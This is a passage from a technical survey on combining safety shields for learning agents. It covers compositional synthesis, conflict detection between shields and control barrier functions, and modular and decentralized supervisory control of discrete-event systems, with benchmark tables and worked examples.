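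Many specifications have the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, then the system guarantees the following". To split such a formula, the designer gives each guarantee its own copy of all the assumptions. Filiot and colleagues save time by dropping assumptions that share no variables with the guarantee, but in one of their test cases this made a solvable problem unsolvable. Even when a solution remains, dropping an assumption can make the shield stricter. For example, a program that grants every request satisfies "if requests keep coming, grants keep coming", but without the assumption it would have to keep issuing grants even when nobody asks.

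### The order of merging

A solver can merge two games, solve the result, discard the losing parts, and then merge in the next game, instead of combining all the games at once. *Compositional Safety LTL Synthesis* (Bansal, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) points out that this makes later merges easier and lets the solver stop as soon as part of the specification turns out to be impossible. The order of merging does not change the final shield, since the proof applies to every merge, but it can greatly affect the running time.

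Bansal and colleagues always combine the two smallest automata first. They reason that if the solver fails on these two, it would probably fail on any other pair. After each combination, they minimize the result by merging states that behave identically on all future inputs. When an automaton exceeds 700 states, or the product of the next pair's sizes exceeds 1,500, the tool switches to a symbolic representation, which describes sets of states by formulas instead of listing them. From then on it no longer minimizes, because this would take too long.

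Brenguier and colleagues instead score each pair of games, favouring pairs that share many variables, involve few variables in total and have a compact symbolic representation. Games that share many variables are more likely to restrict each other, so merging them early is more likely to rule something out.

They also try alternating between the combined game and the small ones. The solver takes a single step in the combined game and finds some new losing states. If a state of a small game is now losing for every value of the variables that game leaves out, the solver marks it as losing there too. It then solves the small games again and repeats until nothing changes. This moves work from the combined game to the small ones, where it often takes less computation.

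Filiot and colleagues compared three orders on a controller for a buffer that passes data from two senders to several receivers. One order combined all the rules at once, another merged them in pairs along a binary tree, and the third used groups that the user chose by hand. In the example they print, each hand-made group has the rules for one sender and one receiver. The following times cover only the solving of the games:

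| Receivers | Automaton states, all rules together | All at once | Binary tree | Chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 0.8 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 3 | 150 | 7 s | 36 s | 7 s |
| 4 | 265 | 37 s | 126 s | 24 s |
| 5 | 531 | 154 s | 266 s | 70 s |
| 6 | 1,116 | 889 s | 1,164 s | 335 s |
| 7 | 2,399 | 2,311 s | over an hour | 1,651 s |

The binary tree was slower than no intermediate merging, taking five times as long with three receivers. Merging in stages saves time only if the intermediate games rule out enough to make up for the time it takes to solve them. With three or more receivers, the groups chosen by someone who understood the controller were the fastest, but each additional receiver still multiplied the time by between three and seven. Without splitting the formula, the designers would have had no controller, because the available tools could not even build the automaton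 for the whole formula with two receivers.

A solver can also use one finished result to guide the search for the next. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks that end, such as delivering a parcel and returning to base. The agent wins such a game only by reaching a goal state, so staying in the winning region is not enough. But every winning strategy stays inside that region, so the solver can discard all other states before merging.

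The tool has two variants. The first computes and minimizes the winning region for each rule separately, then combines them. The second computes the winning region for one rule and explores the game for the next rule only where the first region allows it. This avoids work on states that are useless for the conjunction, but it means the tool cannot minimize the second region before the merge. The second variant solved slightly more problems, though each did better on some of them. Together they solved a notable number of problems that other tools could not.

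### How much faster it is

Splitting makes little difference on small problems. Filiot and colleagues tested a scheduler with a growing number of clients. With two clients, their tool took 0.9 seconds on the whole formula and 0.8 on the parts. With seven, it took 29 seconds on the whole formula and 4 on the parts. Most of the saving came from building the automata, which took 26 seconds for the whole formula and 3 for the parts. Splitting was slower on some other small problems, in one case taking 10 seconds instead of 7.

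Brenguier and colleagues tested 674 problems in which the specification was a single circuit with one error signal. The circuit no longer showed which rules it came from, so they first had to recover the rules. Their program rewrites the error signal as a list of smaller error conditions joined by "or", then builds a game for each condition from only the variables that can affect it. It found at least two such games in 351 of the problems, and the median number of games was 21.

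The results varied with the type of problem:

| Problems | Number | Solved whole | Solved in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean matrix multiplication | 75 | 36 | 75 |
| Washing system with several tanks | 256 | 132 | 152 |
| Load balancing | 68 | 38 | 44 to 45 |
| Buffer controller | 46 | 6 | 10 to 15 |
| AMBA bus arbiter | 108 | 106 | 76 to 93 |

Matrix multiplication suits the method because each cell of the result depends on only one row and one column. In the washing system, some tanks must not fill at the same time, so the parts affect each other, and the gain was smaller. On the AMBA arbiter, which decides which component of a chip may use a shared bus, all three merging methods did worse than solving the problem whole. The separate games probably ruled out too little there to make up for the extra work.

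Of the 674 problems, the standard algorithm solved 572, and at least one merging method solved another 20. Brenguier and colleagues therefore recommend running all the algorithms in parallel and taking the first answer.

Bansal and colleagues report larger gains. They made 2,500 specifications by joining one to five Safety LTL formulas, and allowed 30 minutes for each. Their tool solved 2,325, while Strix, a leading tool for full LTL, solved 1,771. They also tested the symbolic solver by Zhu and colleagues, which they had sped up with a faster automaton translator, and it solved 1,753.

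Nearly all the improvement over the symbolic solver came from the half of the benchmark that did not randomize the variables in each formula. Splitting solved 1,092 of the 1,250 specifications in that half, about twice as many as either of the other tools. Its advantage grew with the number of formulas, because the work of building each automaton depends on the length of its own formula and not on how many others there are. In the other half, where each formula's variables were drawn at random from a pool of 20, the symbolic solver solved all but 20 of the 1,250 specifications, and splitting solved only three more.

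Bansal and colleagues also compared two ways of pruning a game before merging it. One removes only the losing states, while the other also removes every action that could lead to a losing state, which leaves the most permissive shield. They expected the second to produce smaller automata, but it solved only one more specification. Both leave the same number of states, and removing actions does not necessarily shorten the description of those that remain. A shield designer can therefore keep the full sets of allowed actions without adding or saving time.

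None of these problems involved a learning agent, and the LTL specifications had no separate model of the environment. In shielding, a large environment model makes every game large, unless each game can omit the variables that don't affect its rule, as in Brenguier and colleagues' method.

Another option is to split the model itself. *Scaling GR(1) synthesis via a compositional framework for LTL discrete event control* (Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel, 2025) starts from a model of several interacting components. The method takes a few components at a time, computes the most permissive safe controller for that group, and simplifies the result by hiding events that occur only inside the group. It then adds more components and repeats. The final goal can include more than safety, and the most permissive controllers for the groups solve weaker problems that do not rule out that goal. With the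 same underlying solver, this method handled problems up to 1,000 times larger than was possible when the whole model was built first.

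## Finding and repairing conflicts between shields

A correct shield always leaves the agent at least one allowed action. Alshiekh and colleagues require this in their definition of correctness and prove that such a shield cannot deadlock. Two correct shields for the same agent can still leave it with no allowed action when combined, because each may rely on an action that the other forbids.

### Four kinds of conflict

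Three states are enough to show how this happens. From *s*₀ a drone can go left to *s*₁ or right to *s*₂. In *s*₁ it has two actions: *a* violates property 1 and *b* violates property 2. The state might be a canyon where climbing enters closed airspace and descending hits the trees. In *s*₂ everything is safe. Each property has its own most permissive shield:

| State | Shield 1 allows | Shield 2 allows | Both allow |
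|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | left, right | left, right | left, right |
| *s*₁ | *b* | *a* | nothing |
| *s*₂ | everything | everything | everything |

Shield 1 allows left because the drone can still choose *b* in *s*₁, and shield 2 allows it because the drone can still choose *a* there. Each shield is correct for its own property.

If the drone starts in *s*₁, it has no allowed action, and the first check finds the conflict. If it starts in *s*₀, both shields allow left and right, so a check of the current state finds no conflict, but one step later the drone may have no allowed action. Looking one step ahead would catch this case. If ten uneventful states lay between *s*₀ and *s*₁, however, the check would have to look eleven steps ahead.

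The hot-water tank has this kind of conflict. A shield for the water level alone could open the valve at 97 litres, because one second of inflow brings the level to 99 at most and the valve can then close. But the timing rule keeps the valve open for two more seconds, so at 99 litres the level shield would allow only closing the valve while the timing shield would allow only keeping it open. A shield for both rules avoids this by preventing the valve from opening above 93 litres.

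Shields that replace actions can conflict even when some action satisfies them all. Suppose *s*₁ had another action, *c*, that violated neither property. The drone proposes *a*, and shield 1 replaces it with *b*. Shield 2 then replaces *b* with *a*, and the drone enters the closed airspace. Running the shields in the opposite order can break property 2 instead. Either shield could have substituted *c*, but neither is designed to prefer it. Choosing the substitute only from the actions that all the shields allow prevents this conflict.

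Agents can also wait for each other forever. Suppose two robots make the choice in *s*₀ together, each picking 0, picking 1 or waiting. They go right if their numbers differ, go left if their numbers match, and stay in *s*₀ if either waits. Neither knows what the other will pick, so a local shield for either robot can allow only waiting. Both robots then wait forever, even though they could reach *s*₂ in one step if they coordinated. Waiting violates no safety property, so solving a safety game won't reveal the problem.

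### Testing every reachable state

Brorholt and colleagues call two strategies compatible if they share at least one allowed action in every state. For a set of shields, it is enough to test the states that the agent can reach while obeying all of them:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Intersect the sets of actions that the shields allow there. If the intersection is empty, stop and report the path that led to this state.
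3. Otherwise, add every state to which a jointly allowed action could lead, and repeat step 2 for each new state.

If the search ends without finding an empty intersection, the shields always have at least one allowed action in common. In the example, the search stops at *s*₁ and reports the path "*s*₀, left, *s*₁".

The test for conflicts has to include all the shields at once. If three shields allow {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*}, each pair shares an action, but no action satisfies all three.

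The computation this test needs grows with the number of combined states, the number of allowed actions in each and the number of possible outcomes. For example, if a model has 100 states, five actions per state and two outcomes per action, adding four rules with four-state automata produces up to 25,600 combined states and 256,000 transitions. Ten such rules produce up to about a billion transitions. Solving the combined game involves exploring many of the same states and transitions, so a designer who has enough computing power for this test can usually re-solve the game too.

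A much faster test works for some sets of rules. It checks whether each model state has at least one action that every shield allows in every winning state of its automaton. If so, the intersection of the allowed actions is never empty, whatever combination of automaton states the system reaches. For the ten rules, this means reading 4,000 sets of allowed actions instead of searching up to 105 million combined states. Several rules that make valves hold each new setting for three seconds pass the test together, because all of them always allow leaving the valves alone. Adding a rule about the water level makes the test fail, since a valve may have to close when the tank is nearly full. Failing the test doesn't prove that the rules conflict, so the designer then needs to run the full search.

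### When the states cannot be listed

Robots usually have continuous positions and speeds, so a program can't check their states one by one, and trial runs cover only the states that the agent happens to visit. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) check before deployment that the safety requirements leave at least one safe action in every state. They call a shield that passes this check a "proper shield".

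Control engineers face the same problem with control barrier functions. Such a function *h* gives every state *x* a number that is zero or positive when the state is safe. The controller may choose only inputs *u* for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but ever more slowly, and at the edge *h* may not fall any further. Each barrier function therefore allows a set of inputs in each state, much as a shield allows a set of actions. Several functions are compatible if every state has an input that satisfies all of them. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends this requirement to systems that also make sudden jumps between states.

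*Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2022) presents an algorithm that tests compatibility over the whole safe set. At each state it checks, the algorithm computes the largest margin by which a single input can satisfy all the conditions. A negative margin proves that the functions are incompatible. A positive margin proves that they are compatible throughout a small cube around the state, because there is a limit to how fast the conditions can change between states. The algorithm covers the safe set with cubes and divides any undecided cube into smaller ones.

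The algorithm was tested on a system with two state variables whose safe states lay between two ellipses. With inputs of up to 3 in each direction, it took 169 seconds to prove that the two barrier functions were compatible. With inputs of up to 2, it took 23 seconds to find a state where no allowed input satisfied both.

The second result comes from the input limits, not from a conflict between the two functions. The functions set a lower and an upper limit on the same quantity, and these are always 1 apart, so some input would satisfy both if inputs were unlimited. In the state the algorithm found, the condition for the outer ellipse needs an inward push of 5.96, but the inputs can supply at most 5.6, so that barrier function would have failed on its own. Testing each function alone first would therefore show whether to reconcile two rules or redesign one.

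The number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables need 10,000 cubes and six need a trillion. The search can also run forever in borderline cases unless the designer sets a minimum cube size, and with that limit it may show only that the margin is below some value.

Another approach is to choose constraints that can't conflict. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, study systems in which several quantities, such as height or tilt, must each stay between a lower and an upper limit. They prove that the barrier conditions are always compatible if there are as many inputs as quantities and the inputs can steer each quantity independently.

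Their proof uses a test for conditions of the form *c*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ·*u* ≥ 0. These are compatible in a given state exactly when, for all weights λᵢ ≥ 0,

Σ λᵢ*d*ᵢ = 0 implies Σ λᵢ*c*ᵢ ≥ 0.

Conditions conflict if some weighted sum of them cancels the input and leaves a negative number. For example, "accelerate by at least 2" is *u* − 2 ≥ 0 and "accelerate by at most 1" is 1 − *u* ≥ 0. Adding them gives −1 ≥ 0, which is false, so the two conditions conflict. For a pair of limits on one quantity, the sum is proportional to the distance between the limits, so it is always positive.

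The result doesn't cover limits on the inputs, and in Tan and Dimarogonas's example those limits alone determined whether the barrier functions were compatible. Combining several barrier functions into one doesn't create an input that satisfies them all, and Cohen and colleagues point out that early attempts to combine them did not address compatibility.

### Why local shields don't run out of actions

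Local shields avoid empty intersections because each restricts only its own agent's action and always allows at least one. Choosing an allowed action for each agent therefore gives a joint action that every shield allows, provided that no two shields restrict the same agent and the environment accepts every combination of individually available actions. Pair shields can still conflict because two of them may restrict the same agent.

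With local shields, the difficulty appears earlier, during synthesis. The example of the two robots in *s*₀ shows this if we remove the option to wait. If robot 1 picks 0, robot 2 may also pick 0, and they go left. If robot 1 picks 1, robot 2 may also pick 1. Neither choice is safe against everything robot 2 might do, so robot 1 has no local shield, and neither does robot 2. A central shield would allow (0,1) and (1,0). The robots could also agree in advance that robot 1 always picks 0 and robot 2 always picks 1.

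Adalat and colleagues found this problem in three of their six test environments. In one, a simulated warehouse, an unloaded robot must not stay in the way of a robot carrying a requested shelf. In some states the two robots must make matching moves in the same step, and no move by the blocking robot is safe against every move by the carrier.

In another example, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The runner must always have a way back, but a holder might step off its plate at any time. No direct local shield for this rule worked from the starting position. As a baseline for their own method, Adalat and colleagues gave the runner a stricter rule that never lets it enter or pass a door. This made a local shield possible, but it also prevented the runner from crossing to the goal.

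### Four repairs

The repairs have different effects in the three-state example:

| Repair | Allowed in *s*₀ | Result in *s*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Re-solve all the shields jointly | right | the drone never gets there |
| Merge only the conflicting shields | right | the drone never gets there |
| Give property 1 priority | left, right | the drone takes *b* and violates property 2 |
| Use a shared default action | left, right | works only if some action there violates neither property |

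Re-solving the combined game removes *s*₁ and so forbids left. This keeps every behaviour that a correct shield for both properties could allow, but the solver has to handle every combined state that the separate shields leave.

Merging only the conflicting shields can require far fewer game states than merging all of them. If two of the ten rules conflict, their combined game on the 100-state model has 1,600 states, and the other eight separate games have 3,200 in total. A single game for all ten rules would have more than 100 million states. But the designer has to test the set again after each merger, because the merged shield is stricter. In this example, it now forbids left in *s*₀, so it would conflict with any other shield that allowed only left there. In the worst case, the mergers continue until a single central shield remains.

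Shields can also merge while the system runs. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent starts with its own shield. When agents come close together, their shields merge so that they don't reject safe moves across a border. The shields split again when the agents separate. If all the agents gather in one place, the system has to compute a central shield while it runs. To keep the computation manageable, each shield covers only the next *k* steps. Brorholt and colleagues note that such a shield doesn't guarantee safety indefinitely, because a dead end may lie one step later.

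With a priority order, the drone obeys the more important shield when the shields share no action. This takes almost no computation, but it protects only the top property. If priorities are used alone, the drone may also violate the other property needlessly, for example by going left and then violating property 2 when going right would have satisfied both. Priorities therefore work better after re-solving, for situations in which no action can satisfy every rule.

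Designers can also rank the agents. Brorholt and colleagues describe a method in which nearby agents share their plans for the next *k* steps and resolve violations in an agreed order. If an agent can't find a safe plan, it may disturb higher-priority agents. The method requires immediate communication and an environment without chance events, so a lost message or a sudden gust would undermine it.

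If every shield allows a shared default action, such as stopping, wherever the system may need it, the intersection is never empty and the designer doesn't have to re-solve anything. But such an action may not exist. In the corridor example, no single action is safe in both cell 1 and cell 3, and a car at high speed can't stop within one time step. A planned sequence of actions, such as braking to a standstill, can replace the single action, but then the shields have to keep the whole sequence safe.

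### When nothing can enforce all the rules

Sometimes re-solving removes the initial state as well. Suppose that when a drone goes right, the wind can push it into *s*₁ instead of *s*₂. Both actions in *s*₀ can now lead to *s*₁, so the solver removes *s*₀. Each property still has a shield of its own, but no shield can guarantee both, however its components are combined.

The designer then has to change the problem, which for Kim and colleagues means revising the environment's dynamics, the safety requirements or the range of inputs. The drone might get stronger motors, a lower speed limit or a different starting point. If none of these changes is possible, the designer can rank the properties and guarantee only the highest-ranked one. In this example the drone should still go right, because it may reach *s*₂ and satisfy both properties. The safety game can't express this preference because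 it doesn't distinguish an action that might fail from one that certainly will.

A failed search for local shields is weaker evidence of a conflict, because a central shield may still exist, as it does for the two robots that must pick different numbers. In Adalat and colleagues' method, certification fails if the agents' promises don't imply the global rule, or if no action rectangle can enforce those promises from the start.

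### Getting waiting agents moving again

Agents that wait for each other need a different repair, because their shields already satisfy the safety rules. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) reports deadlock with every barrier-function method it tested in a long experiment with several vehicles. Each stuck vehicle kept trying to reach its goal through a region that its safety filter had closed off. The solution was to detect pairs with similar headings and command them to turn away from each other. These commands still passed through the safety filter, so breaking the deadlock couldn't cause a collision.

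*FORMULA* (2026), on robots moving in formation, also leaves the safety constraints in place. When a robot is nearly stationary and the safety penalties outweigh its task, the method temporarily shifts the robot's target position. Both methods act only after the agents are stuck, and a new command may not free them.

In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) try to rule out deadlock in advance for robots that drive along fixed corridors crossing in a shared zone. They define a deadlock as a state in which every robot has stopped, the controller keeps them stopped, and none has cleared the zone. A fixed crossing order would prevent two robots from yielding to each other, but if the first robot broke down, the rest could wait behind it forever.

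The controller therefore includes preferences about which robot should yield to which in the cost it minimizes when choosing accelerations. As a result, a robot starts to yield before the safety constraint forces it to, and the yielding order can change if another robot fails. Rostomyan and colleagues derive conditions on these preferences, and on each robot's ordinary driving controller, that prevent deadlock for any number of robots.

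The method also lets the controller relax the safety constraint by a limited amount, so that it always has a solution, and enlarges the safety margin to compensate. Robots with limited braking will always need some of this extra margin, so they must stay farther from the crossing than the original safety rule required. The method still requires communication, because it needs a central controller that knows every robot's position and speed.

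## Modular and decentralized supervisory control

Control engineers began studying conflicts between separately designed controllers in the 1980s, long before the first shields. Their field, supervisory control, deals with discrete-event systems, which change state only when an event occurs, such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down.

### Plants, supervisors and marked states

The plant is the uncontrolled system. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey of the theory they founded, gives the example of a machine that is idle, working or down. It has four events: the machine starts a job, finishes it, breaks down while working, or returns to idle after a repair.

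A supervisor observes the events so far and determines which events may come next. It can prevent controllable events, such as a machine starting or being repaired, but not uncontrollable ones, such as the machine finishing or breaking down. It also can't force events, so the machine may stay idle even when the supervisor allows it to start.

The theory describes behaviour by languages, which are sets of event sequences. Let *L* contain every sequence that the plant can produce, let Σᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events, and let pre(*K*) contain every opening stretch of the sequences in *K*, including the complete sequences. The language *K* is controllable if

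pre(*K*)Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ pre(*K*),

which means that no uncontrollable event can take the plant out of *K*. "The machine never breaks down" is not controllable, because a working machine can break down at any time. The only way to enforce it is never to start the machine. "The machine never starts again after a breakdown" is controllable, because the supervisor can prevent every later start. Ramadge and Wonham report that every language *K* has a largest controllable part, *K*↑, which corresponds to the most permissive shield.

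Designers also mark the states in which a task is complete, here the idle state. A supervisor is nonblocking if the plant can still reach a marked state whatever has happened so far. A supervisor that forbids repairs is blocking, because the machine can never return to idle after a breakdown. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) defines the standard goal as a supervisor that is safe and nonblocking, restricts only controllable events, and restricts no more than necessary.

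### When separate supervisors match a single one

Suppose one supervisor enforces *K*₁, another enforces *K*₂, and the plant may do only what both allow. The combination can be blocking even if each supervisor is nonblocking. Wonham and Ramadge (1988), in *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, worked out conditions under which separate design succeeds. The main one is that the languages are nonconflicting:

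pre(*K*₁ ∩ *K*₂) = pre(*K*₁) ∩ pre(*K*₂).

If a sequence can still grow into a complete run of *K*₁ and into a complete run of *K*₂, it must also be able to grow into a single run that belongs to both. The modular theorem states that if *K*₁↑ and *K*₂↑ are nonconflicting, then

*K*₁↑ ∩ *K*₂↑ = (*K*₁ ∩ *K*₂)↑.

The left side is what the separate supervisors allow together, and the right side is what the best single supervisor allows.

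The condition can fail when two machines share a clamp and a drill. Machine 1 takes the clamp and then the drill, machine 2 takes the drill and then the clamp, and each returns both tools when it finishes. Taking a tool is controllable, but returning the tools is not. The only marked state is when both machines are idle. One supervisor prevents the machines from holding the clamp at the same time, and another does the same for the drill.

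| Tools held by machines 1 and 2 | Clamp supervisor | Drill supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 0 and 2, 1 and 0, 2 and 0 | allows | allows |
| 1 and 1 | allows | allows |
| 2 and 1 | allows | forbids |
| 1 and 2 | forbids | allows |
| 2 and 2 | forbids | forbids |

When machine 1 holds the clamp and machine 2 holds the drill, the clamp supervisor would let machine 1 take the drill and finish, and the drill supervisor would let machine 2 take the clamp and finish. Together they allow neither, so the machines are stuck. The supervisors' languages conflict because the sequence leading to this state can continue to a complete run under either supervisor alone but not under both. The best single supervisor avoids this by never letting the machines hold one tool each.

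If both machines take the clamp first, the clamp supervisor lets only one machine begin at a time, and that machine can always get the drill and finish. The languages are now nonconflicting, so the two supervisors together match the best single supervisor.

Ramadge and Wonham apply the theorem to a factory in which two machines feed a buffer and a third takes parts from it. The plant has 27 states. The rules forbid overfilling the buffer or taking from it when it is empty, and they fix the order of repairs. A single supervisor for all the rules has 96 states and 302 transitions. The modular design achieves the same effect with several much simpler supervisors. One counts the parts in the buffer and keeps the third machine from starting when the buffer is empty. Another keeps a slot free for each feeding machine that is already working, because it can't prevent a working machine from finishing.

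Separate design can also take less computation. For a plant with *m* states and two rules with *n* automaton states each, checking controllability takes time proportional to *nm* for each rule alone and *n*²*m* for both together. With 1,000 plant states and 50 automaton states per rule, the two separate checks take about 100,000 steps in total, and the combined check takes about 2.5 million. But the designer still has to check that the languages don't conflict, which generally requires searching the combined system, as the compatibility test for shields does.

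### Why safety rules alone never conflict

If the designer cares only about safety, every sequence that breaks no rule counts as complete, so pre(*K*) = *K*. Two such languages never conflict, because any sequence that both allow is already complete in both. Ramadge and Wonham conclude that separately designed supervisors for safety rules together always match the best single supervisor.

A supervisor may let the plant stop, but a shield must always leave the agent an action. For example, if two machines are stuck with one tool each, they have broken no safety rule, so a supervisor that only has to be safe may leave them there. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, point out that this makes it trivial to check whether a safe supervisor exists. The designer only has to test the supervisor that forbids every controllable event, because if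 that one isn't safe, no supervisor is.

Marked states can express the extra requirement that a shield always leave the agent at least one action. The designer splits each time step into the agent's action, which is controllable, and the environment's response, which is not, and marks only the states between the two. States where the agent must choose are unmarked, so a nonblocking supervisor must allow at least one action in each of them. The environment always responds, so the system can't get stuck anywhere else. In this model, the safe nonblocking supervisors are exactly the correct shields.

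With this marking, the conflict between the drone's two shields in the canyon becomes a language conflict.

Requiring that the plant can always reach a marked state also makes synthesis slower. The standard algorithm, as Ehlers and colleagues describe it, removes states in which an uncontrollable event could break a rule, and states from which the plant can't reach a marked state. Removing states of one kind can create more of the other, so the algorithm repeats both steps. For a plant with *n* states and a specification with *m*, its worst-case running time is proportional to *n*²*m*², compared with *nm* for safety alone.

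### The limits of modular design

These times are polynomial in the number of plant states, which grows exponentially with the number of components. *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework* (Gohari and Wonham, 2000) shows that, in general, a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely to exist for plants made of many components or specifications made of many rules.

*PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems* (Rohloff and Lafortune, 2005) proves that many of these problems are PSPACE-complete, which means that every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case. Modular design can therefore help with many systems, but not all.

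Synthesis is easier for some special structures. Ramadge and Wonham consider components that share no events, at most *k* of which may be in a critical state at once. If the supervisor only coordinates the components and leaves each able to carry out all its own runs, the designer can find the least restrictive solution in time polynomial in the number of components and their size. If the components share even one event, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the general problem, although further restrictions on the shared events can make it easy again. Agents that all move at each tick of a common clock share that tick, so a shield designer can't count on this polynomial-time method for them.

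### Compositional nonblocking synthesis

Many practical methods split the model, solving and simplifying a few components at a time so that the solver never has to build the full plant. The solver hides events that occur only inside a group of components and merges states that the rest of the system can't distinguish, but it must preserve any difference that could cause blocking. For example, if a hidden event leaves a machine unable to return the drill, the solver must not merge the states before and after that event.

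Another approach keeps the separate supervisors and adds coordinators. *Markov Clustering based Fully Automated Nonblocking Hierarchical Supervisory Control* (2025) computes a supervisor for each rule, simplifies them, and then designs coordinators solely to remove blocking states. A clustering algorithm chooses which supervisors to group. For the clamp and the drill, a coordinator would only have to prevent machine 1 from holding the clamp while machine 2 holds the drill. Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune build similar "coordinating filters" from simplified models that preserve conflicts.

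When a solver considers a group of components in isolation, it may find dangers that the rest of the plant rules out. *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* gives an example in which two components can't prevent a harmful event, but a third never allows it at that point. The solver therefore provisionally treats uncontrollable events shared with other components as preventable. Wherever it relies on this assumption, it adds a transition to a dead state, so a later step will fail unless the rest of the system prevents the event.

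The paper compared this method with building the whole plant first, allowing 30 minutes per problem. These are some of the results:

| Problems | Number | Solved whole | Solved in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | 81 | 50 | 71 |
| Robot search mission | 81 | 17 | 29 |
| Dining philosophers | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Transfer line | 81 | 30 | 29 |
| Air traffic, solvable cases | 45 | 35 | 20 |

The largest problem the method solved was a robot avoiding moving obstacles, with 2¹²⁷ possible combinations of component states. In a version with 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, the largest plant it had to solve had only 5,180 states, and the whole computation took 380 seconds. These results come from benchmarks, not industrial plants, and the counts of combinations include some that the system can never reach.

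The air traffic problems show how grouping can fail. The solver always combined the first two components on its list, and therefore started with monitors for different flight heights. These hardly interact, so combining them multiplied the number of states and left no internal events to hide. In the dining philosophers problem, the components sit in a ring and the solver added them in order, so each new neighbour made more events internal. Both results fit Brenguier and colleagues' preference for first merging games that share many variables.

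### Supervisors that observe only part of the plant

In decentralized control, several supervisors act on the same plant, and each observes only some of its events. A fusion rule combines their decisions. Suppose two supervisors control a furnace with two vents, and each observes only one vent. Each sends one bit, which is 1 if its vent is open. Different safety rules then need different fusion rules:

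| The furnace may run if | Fusion rule |
|---|---|
| Both vents are open | Run if both bits are 1 (AND) |
| At least one vent is open | Run if at least one bit is 1 (OR) |
| Exactly one vent is open | Run if the bits differ (XOR) |

The AND rule is the most studied because it lets any supervisor stop an event on its own. In 1992, Rudie and Wonham introduced a condition for this rule called co-observability. It requires that whenever an event must not happen, at least one supervisor that controls the event can tell this from its own observations.

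Let *P*ⱼ(*s*) be the part of the sequence *s* that supervisor *j* observes. Suppose that *s* is in *K* and the controllable event σ could come next, but *s*σ is not in *K*. Then there must be a supervisor *j* that controls σ such that *t*σ is not in *K* for any *t* in *K* with *P*ⱼ(*t*) = *P*ⱼ(*s*). In their survey, Ramadge and Wonham state that, for a safety specification, local supervisors can achieve exactly *K* if and only if *K* is controllable and meets a condition of this kind.

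The furnace that needs at least one open vent fails this test. When both vents are closed, neither supervisor can tell whether the other vent is open, so neither can determine that the furnace must stop. The OR rule solves the problem because a supervisor that observes an open vent can safely let the furnace run.

*Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) shows that the fusion rule also affects whether an algorithm can find the supervisors. For AND and OR, an algorithm can determine whether suitable supervisors exist, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the plant but exponential in the number of supervisors. For XOR, the problem is undecidable even with two supervisors that send one bit each, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

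Yin's proof uses the Thue word problem. It gives a list of rewriting rules, such as replacing "ab" with "ba" or the reverse, and asks whether they can turn a word α into a word β. No algorithm can solve every case. Yin constructs a plant with three kinds of runs:

1. In some runs, both supervisors observe the same word, and their bits must agree. Each word therefore has a single bit, whichever supervisor observes it.
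2. In others, one supervisor observes a word and the other observes the result of a single rewriting step. Their bits must again agree, so all words connected by rewriting have the same bit.
3. In one run, the supervisors observe α and β, and their bits must differ.

Suitable supervisors exist exactly when rewriting can't turn α into β, so an algorithm that decides whether they exist would also solve the word problem.

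An older result shows that the difficulty remains even when observers pass on everything they have observed. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, with a journal version in 2004, studied whether the separate observations of several observers, taken together, are enough to tell if a run meets its specification. This is decidable for one observer but undecidable for two or more. Tripakis also shows that a related control problem is undecidable.

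A local shield must always leave at least one action available, so it can't keep the system safe by stopping it. According to *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015), it is decidable whether local supervisors exist that enforce safety alone, but undecidable if they must also be nonblocking. The decidability result for safety alone therefore doesn't cover shields. Tripakis and Amato (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*, state that for agents without communication, it is undecidable in general whether local observations are enough to enforce safety.

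Limiting memory avoids this obstacle. Yin notes that if each supervisor is limited to a fixed number of states, an algorithm can in principle try every possible set of supervisors. Tripakis and Amato similarly search for shields that use the current observation and perhaps a bounded history. If such a search fails, a shield with more memory may still exist.

Even with a single supervisor, partial observation can also mean that no unique most permissive solution exists. Allowing an unobservable event increases uncertainty about the plant's state, so the supervisor may have to forbid more later. Designers often settle for a normal language, in which the observed events alone determine whether a run is allowed. The specification always contains a largest normal language.

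Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with two vehicles on a one-way track of four sections. The vehicles must never be in the same section at the same time, and one border between sections has no detector. The desired behaviour has 30 states, and its largest controllable normal part has 26. The supervisor makes the second vehicle wait at the station until the first has entered the fourth section.

Komenda and Masopust (2023), in *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation*, look for conditions under which local supervisors together achieve the largest normal language for the whole system. Miao, Komenda and colleagues (2026), in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, prove that verifying observation consistency, a condition used in modular design, is undecidable even for systems with only five events.

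### What carries over to shields

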